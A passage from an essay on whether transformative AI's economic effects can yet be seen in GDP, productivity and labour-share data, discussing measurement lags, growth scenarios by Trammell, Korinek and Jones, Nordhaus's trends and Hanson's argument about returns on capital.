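None of these figures marks a threshold. In *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, the economist distinguishes between a one-off jump to a higher growth rate, a growth rate that keeps rising without bound, and output that approaches infinity in finite time. One year's growth figure isn't enough to tell which of these is happening.

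### How late are the figures?

People who think the transition has begun can reply that it would appear in economic data last. A speed-up like the one METR estimated at Anthropic could easily fail to show up in GDP. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at what it costs, so a laboratory that makes twice as many discoveries on the same budget adds nothing extra to GDP that year.

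The delay between progress in the laboratory and its economic effects is a good reason not to treat flat productivity figures as proof that AI isn't advancing. But the delay can't last long if the effects are as large as some forecasters predict. Suppose sales of AI services are 0.2 per cent of GDP and triple every year without replacing other spending. They would add 0.4 percentage points to growth in the first year, 1.2 in the second and 3.6 in the third. Anyone who still blames the delay for flat figures after several years of rapid progress has to explain why sales stopped growing or what they replaced.

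*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's institute, gives a forecast that we can check soon. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 per cent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, or nearly 4 percentage points a year over four years. This is about eight times the trend Nordhaus found, so it should be visible well before 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

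The extreme scenario also reaches 15 per cent growth when capital's share is only 55 per cent, far below the 80 per cent in Nordhaus's simulation. His date of 2100 is therefore when the current trend would meet his model's conditions, and a faster kind of automation could meet them much sooner.

GDP may also be the wrong thing to watch. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that it tracks prosperity well across countries and over time, but poorly across different possible futures. Real GDP weights improvements in a good or service according to how much people spend on it. If AI makes medical diagnosis almost free, spending on diagnosis may shrink, and further improvements will then add little to real GDP, however many lives they save. Trammell told Epoch AI in an interview that real GDP "is not a quantity". This weakens GDP as a measure of technological progress,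 but it is still the right test for predictions of 30 per cent GDP growth.

Returns on investment could give an earlier signal. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that a technology can bring explosive growth only if it greatly raises the return on capital, because high returns let investors reinvest much more wealth. On past trends, he expected that to take another century and a half. Profits from data centres already in use would be better evidence of such returns than share prices, which also reflect investors' hopes.
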